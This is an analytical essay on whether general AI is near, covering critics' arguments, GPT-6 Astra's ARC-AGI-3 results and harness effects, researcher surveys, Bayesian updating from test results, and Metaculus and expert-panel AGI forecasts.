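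The premise about modelling matters only if building an AGI requires a model of the human nervous system. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person, without anyone writing equations for how people play. A defender of the premise would have to explain why some other abilities require copying the brain.

Ragnar Fjelland reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). He revives Dreyfus's view that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, and that they acquire it by having a body, growing up and belonging to a culture. He argues that computers are not in the world in this sense. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he adds that understanding causes requires more than finding correlations. Children learn about causes partly by acting and seeing what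 happens.

Neural networks have weakened the first part of this argument, because they acquire skills that nobody has put into words. The part about causes is also weaker, because Astra learned the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by acting and seeing what changed. A machine that can act in an environment can therefore learn some of the causes in that environment.

Fjelland could rightly say that a small grid of coloured squares is not the world, and LeCun's examples of cars and robots support him about present systems. But the disagreement is then about how much of the world a machine can act in and learn from, and engineers can change that. Neither Fjelland nor Landgrebe and Smith show that open-ended context sets a limit no machine could pass. They give good reasons to distrust results from closed environments, but other critics have the same reasons and don't claim that AGI is impossible.

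### What GPT-6 Astra's result shows

At the briefing for Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition or further evidence. In its written announcement, OpenAI claims only that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the test can no longer measure improvement. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI.

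ARC Prize confirmed the 99.9% score that OpenAI relied on and called the model a step change, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two organisations do not contradict each other about the test, since a system can score almost perfectly on a test that does not cover everything an AGI must do. ARC Prize is cautious because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. It also defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which no set of grid games could establish.

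ARC Prize had already said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet had also said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and the improvement was rapid. ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that machines would still need more actions than people even when they solved a game. In the run that it compared with people, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

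#### The two scores

Astra scored 99.9% using a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, which ARC Prize's standard harness does not do. Constantin (2026) concludes in the title that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but a comparison with OpenAI's previous model suggests that this is only partly right.

| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
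|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself in July, so the test conditions may not exactly match ARC Prize's. If that score is accepted, switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points with one harness and 62 with the other, while changing the harness added less, 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which makes the model's contribution look much larger than it was.

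Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. Under the standard harness, every company's model is tested in the same way, but a model can carry forward only its notes. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score may be the better one to compare with human results. Chollet said in July that settings are acceptable if they weren't developed for the test and every customer can use them, and OpenAI says that its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra had not yet done.

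Preserving Astra's reasoning made the most difference at the "low" reasoning setting, where its score rose from 17.5% with the standard harness to 98.0%. At the maximum setting the gap was only 36 points. The standard harness thus seems to measure, in large part, how well a model chooses what to write down for itself. This supports the view that memory is a separate part of intelligence, and also shows that engineers can supply some of that memory from outside the model.

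#### The gap between a test and a definition

Other critics argued that the score did not establish AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that there would probably never be a single test of general intelligence. He was also very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but one such failure would prove little, because competent adults also fail at things some children find easy. The number and importance of the failures would matter more.

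Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that AGI has no stable definition by which to judge the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's charter describes AGI as needing little supervision and outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A game score is indirect evidence of that, and the office tests in the announcement are more relevant. On one of them, Agents' Last Exam, Astra scored 59.3% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%, a modest lead for a model described as the start of a new era.

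Astra's result is good evidence that a machine can efficiently learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world by acting in it. This counts against the view that language models can only repeat familiar patterns. It does little to weaken LeCun's position, since he already accepted that such models do well where events are predictable.

### Where the sides part

#### Whether behaviour is enough

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two kinds of criticism. Prescriptive critics say that an AGI must work in a certain way as well as pass the test. Empirical critics say that a system built in a particular way will not pass. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism and think that people should improve a test if it is too easy. Chen and colleagues also rely on behaviour. A published reply to their comment objects that people and language models are not black boxes of the same kind, because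 the concept of intelligence comes from human beings, while engineers designed language models to predict tokens.

Knowing how a system works can be useful evidence without being part of the definition of intelligence. Nobody can test a model in every context, but people can better predict how it will behave in untested ones if they know what produced its answers. Marcus says that without this knowledge he is less confident about what Astra can and cannot do. For the Winograd schemas, though, further tests of behaviour settled much of the question. Elazar's team exposed RoBERTa's weakness by changing the sentences, without looking inside the model.

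#### Whether failures are matters of degree

If a model fails in new contexts because it is somewhat unreliable, further progress should fix most of the failures, but if it lacks an ability, progress on other things may never help. Scores can mislead in both directions. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showing that all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

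Small differences in reliability also have large effects on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A critic who sees the 37% success rate may therefore mistake a slightly high error rate for a missing ability.

The ARC-AGI-3 results somewhat support the other reading. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to figure out how a game works and then play it about as efficiently as people, or not to figure it out at all. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores to 20 November 2026, also shows that models with almost equal scores on the earlier puzzles can score very differently on the games.

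| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles with solved examples) | ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Some of the gap may come from differences in harness, which the list does not specify. But at 70 points, the gap is larger than the difference the harness made for Sol or Astra. Being able to infer a rule from supplied examples evidently does not ensure the ability to discover one by acting. Large models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97% by November, so developers have been able to provide whatever the smaller models lack by familiar means. Even a failure that marks a difference in kind between two models can therefore disappear with the next generation.

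#### Whether generality needs learning that lasts

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. His measured IQ after the operation was 112, slightly higher than before. Most people would say he had general intelligence, which suggests that lasting learning is not essential to it. But he could not have learned a new profession, and he relied on knowledge he had acquired before the operation.

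A language model is in a similar position, except that it starts with far more knowledge and can search its notes much faster than a person could. If AGI means reasoning well about whatever information is at hand, learning from context may be almost enough. If it means being able to take over most jobs, as OpenAI's charter implies, a system must get better at a job over months, and it is not yet clear whether notes can achieve that. The disagreement is partly about which definition of AGI to use.

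### What researchers think about scaling

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 researchers, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues put related questions to 327 people who had each published at least two papers on language processing in the previous three years, and reported the answers in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. However, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. Many of these researchers evidently believed that scaling would bring AGI nearer but would not be enough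 to reach it. They also overestimated their colleagues' confidence in scaling, expecting on average that 47% would agree it was enough.

Both surveys are weak evidence about the situation now. The respondents chose to take part, and enthusiasts at companies may have been less likely to do so than academics. Both surveys also came well before the models that learned the ARC-AGI-3 games. The meaning of "current approaches" changed too. In 2022 it mostly meant training larger networks on more text. By the time of Astra, companies were also using large amounts of reinforcement learning and giving models searchable notes. A respondent could reasonably count those as either more scaling or the new ideas that the sceptics had said were necessary.

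## What should a forecaster infer from this progress?

Most of the results on context justify only a small rise in the estimated chance that AGI is near, because systems well short of AGI could have produced them. Published forecasts do not establish how small the rise should be, and they cover different events. In October 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in 2027, while a panel of experts surveyed that spring expected AGI around 2050.

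### How far one result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule says how much a new result should change an estimate:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if AGI is near ÷ chance of the result if it is not)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of AGI within five years, and a model then passes a new test of context. The forecaster's initial odds, the chance that AGI arrives in that time divided by the chance that it doesn't, are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the chance of a pass is 0.9 when AGI is that near and 0.6 when it is not, the pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise to 0.375 and the estimate to 27%. If the 0.6 were 0.1, the pass would multiply the odds by 9, raising them to 2.25 and the estimate to 69%.

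The numbers are illustrative. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both accept the 0.9, since almost anyone would expect a system close to AGI to handle context well. They disagree about the false-positive rate, which is the chance of a pass when AGI is not near. Shortcuts, leaked answers and practice on similar questions all raise it. Someone who had put this rate at 0.1 for the Winograd challenge would have raised their probability that AGI is near from 20% to 69% when RoBERTa passed in 2019. Ed Hovy, who thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, had reason to put the rate much higher and so to change his estimate very little.

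| Chance of a pass if AGI is not near | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 3% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.6, a pass adds 7 points and a failure subtracts 14. A fairly easy test can be worth running, because a system that fails it is unlikely to be near AGI.

Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. Passing two tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate from 20% to 36%, but only if the first pass did not make the second more likely for some other reason. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, perhaps because newer models are larger, so a run of good scores is weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

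### The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI

In January 2020 a Metaculus user called Anthony opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its criteria appear in an older wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* One system has to be able to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, the competition whose five-minute format Levesque criticised;
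2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge, such as WinoGrande;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

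The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in the game. This rules out four specialised programs in one package. Either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by vote.

#### Which criteria have systems met?

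Different systems have met or approached the criteria separately. The fine-tuned model that scored 91.3% on WinoGrande meets the Winograd criterion taken alone, but it was a specialist. GPT-4, which could attempt the other tasks, scored only 87.5%. A newer general model would probably pass, though this is an inference.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the 75th percentile in 2016, which was 600. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data kept to the limit of ten papers. In 2018 an OpenAI program built for exploring games sometimes found all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not have sat an exam.

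The best evidence on the Turing test is GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations. It is hard to say whether that would have earned a Loebner silver medal, because the competition no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the medal is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge trying to expose the machine.

The question was still open in October 2026, so nobody had yet satisfied Metaculus that one system could do all four things. When Greg Brockman spoke of having reached AGI, he was not claiming that Astra met these criteria.

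#### Why the expected date moved

The median is the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance of success. It was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and later moved up to January 2026. When *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a prediction market on the same event, opened, the median was 18 October 2025. That date passed without a result, and the median has since moved both earlier and later. Metaculus also asks about a "general" AI, which must meet harder criteria, including a two-hour Turing test.

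| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | not recorded |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later. The passage of time could account for the whole shift, even if forecasters became no more pessimistic. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of success before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Once the January date had passed without success, the first 25% was ruled out. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median should be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of success. If the probability was spread evenly between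 April 2027 and June 2030, that date is in November 2028. More of the probability probably fell early in that period, which would make the date some months sooner and close to the actual June 2026 median of 23 June 2028.

Doubts about the remaining criteria may have contributed. One trader in the prediction market bet against success because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a company has little commercial reason to have its best model spend days on an old Atari game. General pessimism about AI is a poor explanation, because the median for the harder question moved slightly earlier between October 2025 and June 2026. The site's list of key factors is no help, because by October 2025 users had given 27 votes to a war over Taiwan and 22 to an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, but only one to evidence of reliable work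 over more than 50 steps.

By late October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI had moved more than nine months earlier, and the median for general AI had moved more than two years earlier. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in between could have caused these changes, but the timing does not prove that it did. The change in both forecasts suggests that forecasters had revised their view of AI progress as a whole, not just their reading of the four criteria.

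The October forecast also gave a 25% chance of success before 23 September 2026, a date already in the past. A success can still be dated that early because the rules use the day a system's abilities first become public, even if the judges approve it later. Some forecasters may therefore think an existing system already qualifies, though others may not have updated their predictions.

### Forecasts tied to a test that disappears

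Forecasters use proxy tests because "AGI" is too vague to score, but a test can disappear before anyone settles the forecast. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), which opened in December 2016, asked whether the contest would bring significant progress, and 72 forecasters gave that a 33% chance. In June 2018, Anthony (2018) asked *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, and forecasters settled on 88.7. Metaculus resolved both questions as ambiguous without giving a reason, but the contest ran only once, in 2016, so there was probably no official result to use.

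The forecast of 88.7 was good in substance, since RoBERTa reached 90.1% on the original sentences in 2019, but nobody got credit for it.

The Loebner Prize's organisers held its last competition in 2019, in a new format without judges. Two years later a user opened Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which also resolved as ambiguous. The weakly general AI question avoids part of this problem by requiring a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but people then have to judge what counts as the same type.

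### What the expert panels are forecasting

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's panel of AI researchers, economists, policy experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If it happens at all, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

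The median expert's forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% times 50%). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5%. The conditional forecast is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the overall chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

Other forecasters have set an easier target or none. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. The report makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is "AGI 2027". It marks its own predictions each year, and judged two of last year's ten right, five partly right and three wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Lee points out that the AGI prediction has no definition, so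 nobody knows what would make it wrong.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system meets the four criteria | September 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can replace the human programmers at an AI company | 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system meets the harder criteria for general AI | November 2030 |
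| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

A person could consistently believe every dated row except the undefined one, because the later events are harder. A 2022 tournament and a follow-up survey show how much the wording matters. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave a median date of 2060 for a system meeting criteria much like those on Metaculus. In the survey, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when AGI was defined as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. The gap is large enough to matter, even though the comparison is loose because the survey had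 more respondents and didn't reward accuracy.

The AI Futures Project tries to forecast real work instead of test scores. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates the present uplift at 2 and treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figure is too low, since people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Uplift minus one is 1 on Kokotajlo's estimate and 0.04 at his lower bound, a 25-fold difference. That is between four and five doublings, so if uplift minus one doubled every year, the expected date would differ by more than four years. Forecasting something closer to real work makes the forecast more relevant, but forecasters still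 have to agree on the present uplift.

### Have the experts been too cautious?

On test scores, often yes. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the 2022 tournament, too, respondents underestimated scores on three well-known tests, and superforecasters did so most, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

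The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic than it looks. The set had 15 problems. The four leading models at the time had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those four had solved.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same tendency to underestimate progress in newer results, including his own forecasts as a member of the panel. He expected the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. This error is common but not universal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two tests, fairly close on two others, and clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of computer security, where they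 missed by 20 points.

An early pass can mean that general ability is growing faster than expected, or that the test needed less general ability than people thought. The second explanation largely accounts for the Winograd challenge. A forecaster should therefore not simply take five years off a forecast of AGI because a programming score arrived five years early. Todd's other comparisons are useful because they do not depend on tests. Revenue at the leading AI companies exceeded the superforecasters' predictions, which suggests that the gains are useful to customers. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Slow adoption could explain the lack of a large effect even if the systems were very capable, so it is only weak evidence that the tests overstate ability.

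### Which observations would tell forecasters most?

A result is informative if a system near AGI would almost certainly produce it and other systems almost certainly would not. Many familiar measures don't meet this standard. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it assessed which future findings would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux. The project was about AI's dangers rather than the arrival of AGI, but the same problem arises in forecasting AGI when both sides expect the progress anyway.

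#### Contexts that developers could not prepare for

New material reduces the false-positive rate because a system cannot pass by remembering answers. A new format also makes practice on similar questions less useful. *The flawed Turing test* recommends changing the conditions, adding requirements and even being unfair, in ways that would defeat an overtrained narrow system but not a real intelligence. Suppose this lowers the chance of a pass from 0.9 to 0.8 for systems near AGI, and from 0.6 to 0.2 for the rest. The ratio between the two chances rises from 1.5 to 4, so a forecaster who gave a system a 20% chance of being near AGI should raise that to 50% after a pass, instead of 27%.

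This advantage fades once a format is public. By the time Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, developers had had about six months to prepare for that kind of game. A test organiser could measure the effect of preparation by giving the same model the published games and a new kind of game on the same day. A small drop in score on the new kind would be better evidence of generality than another high score on the published games.

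#### Gains that nobody trained for

When a company trains a model on examples of a task, the model will probably improve at that task whether or not AGI is near. Improvement at something the company did not train for is harder to explain without some general ability. In speech, for example, the audio-language models that Moure's team checked generally did no better with the right speaker's clinical description than with someone else's. If a later model made fewer errors with the right description than with a wrong one, and its developer had used no such descriptions in training, forecasters would have reason to noticeably raise their estimates of the chance that AGI is near.

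A forecaster would need to know what was in the training data, which companies seldom disclose. A developer could give an independent auditor a list of its training tasks before the auditor chose the test. Without an arrangement like this, outsiders have to allow that the company may have trained for the task, which makes the result weaker evidence of general intelligence.

#### Meeting every requirement

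Suppose a system near AGI meets each requirement of a task with probability 0.99, and a weaker system does so with probability 0.90. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is near AGI, seeing it meet one requirement raises that estimate only to 22%, because the likelihood ratio is 1.1. If a task has 16 independent requirements, close to the CL-bench average, the stronger system meets all of them 85% of the time and the weaker one 19% of the time. One complete success then has a likelihood ratio of 4.6 and raises the estimate from 20% to 53%.

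Real requirements are not independent. On CL-bench, failures tend to occur together, so a weak system gets everything right more often than this calculation implies, and a single success is weaker evidence of ability. Testing a system several times on each of many tasks would show whether it succeeds consistently.

Failures are informative only if a system near AGI would be likely to succeed. This is unknown for CL-bench, because it has no human baseline. A model's score of 23.7% would be strong evidence against its being near AGI if people met every requirement 90% of the time, but very weak evidence if they did so 30% of the time.
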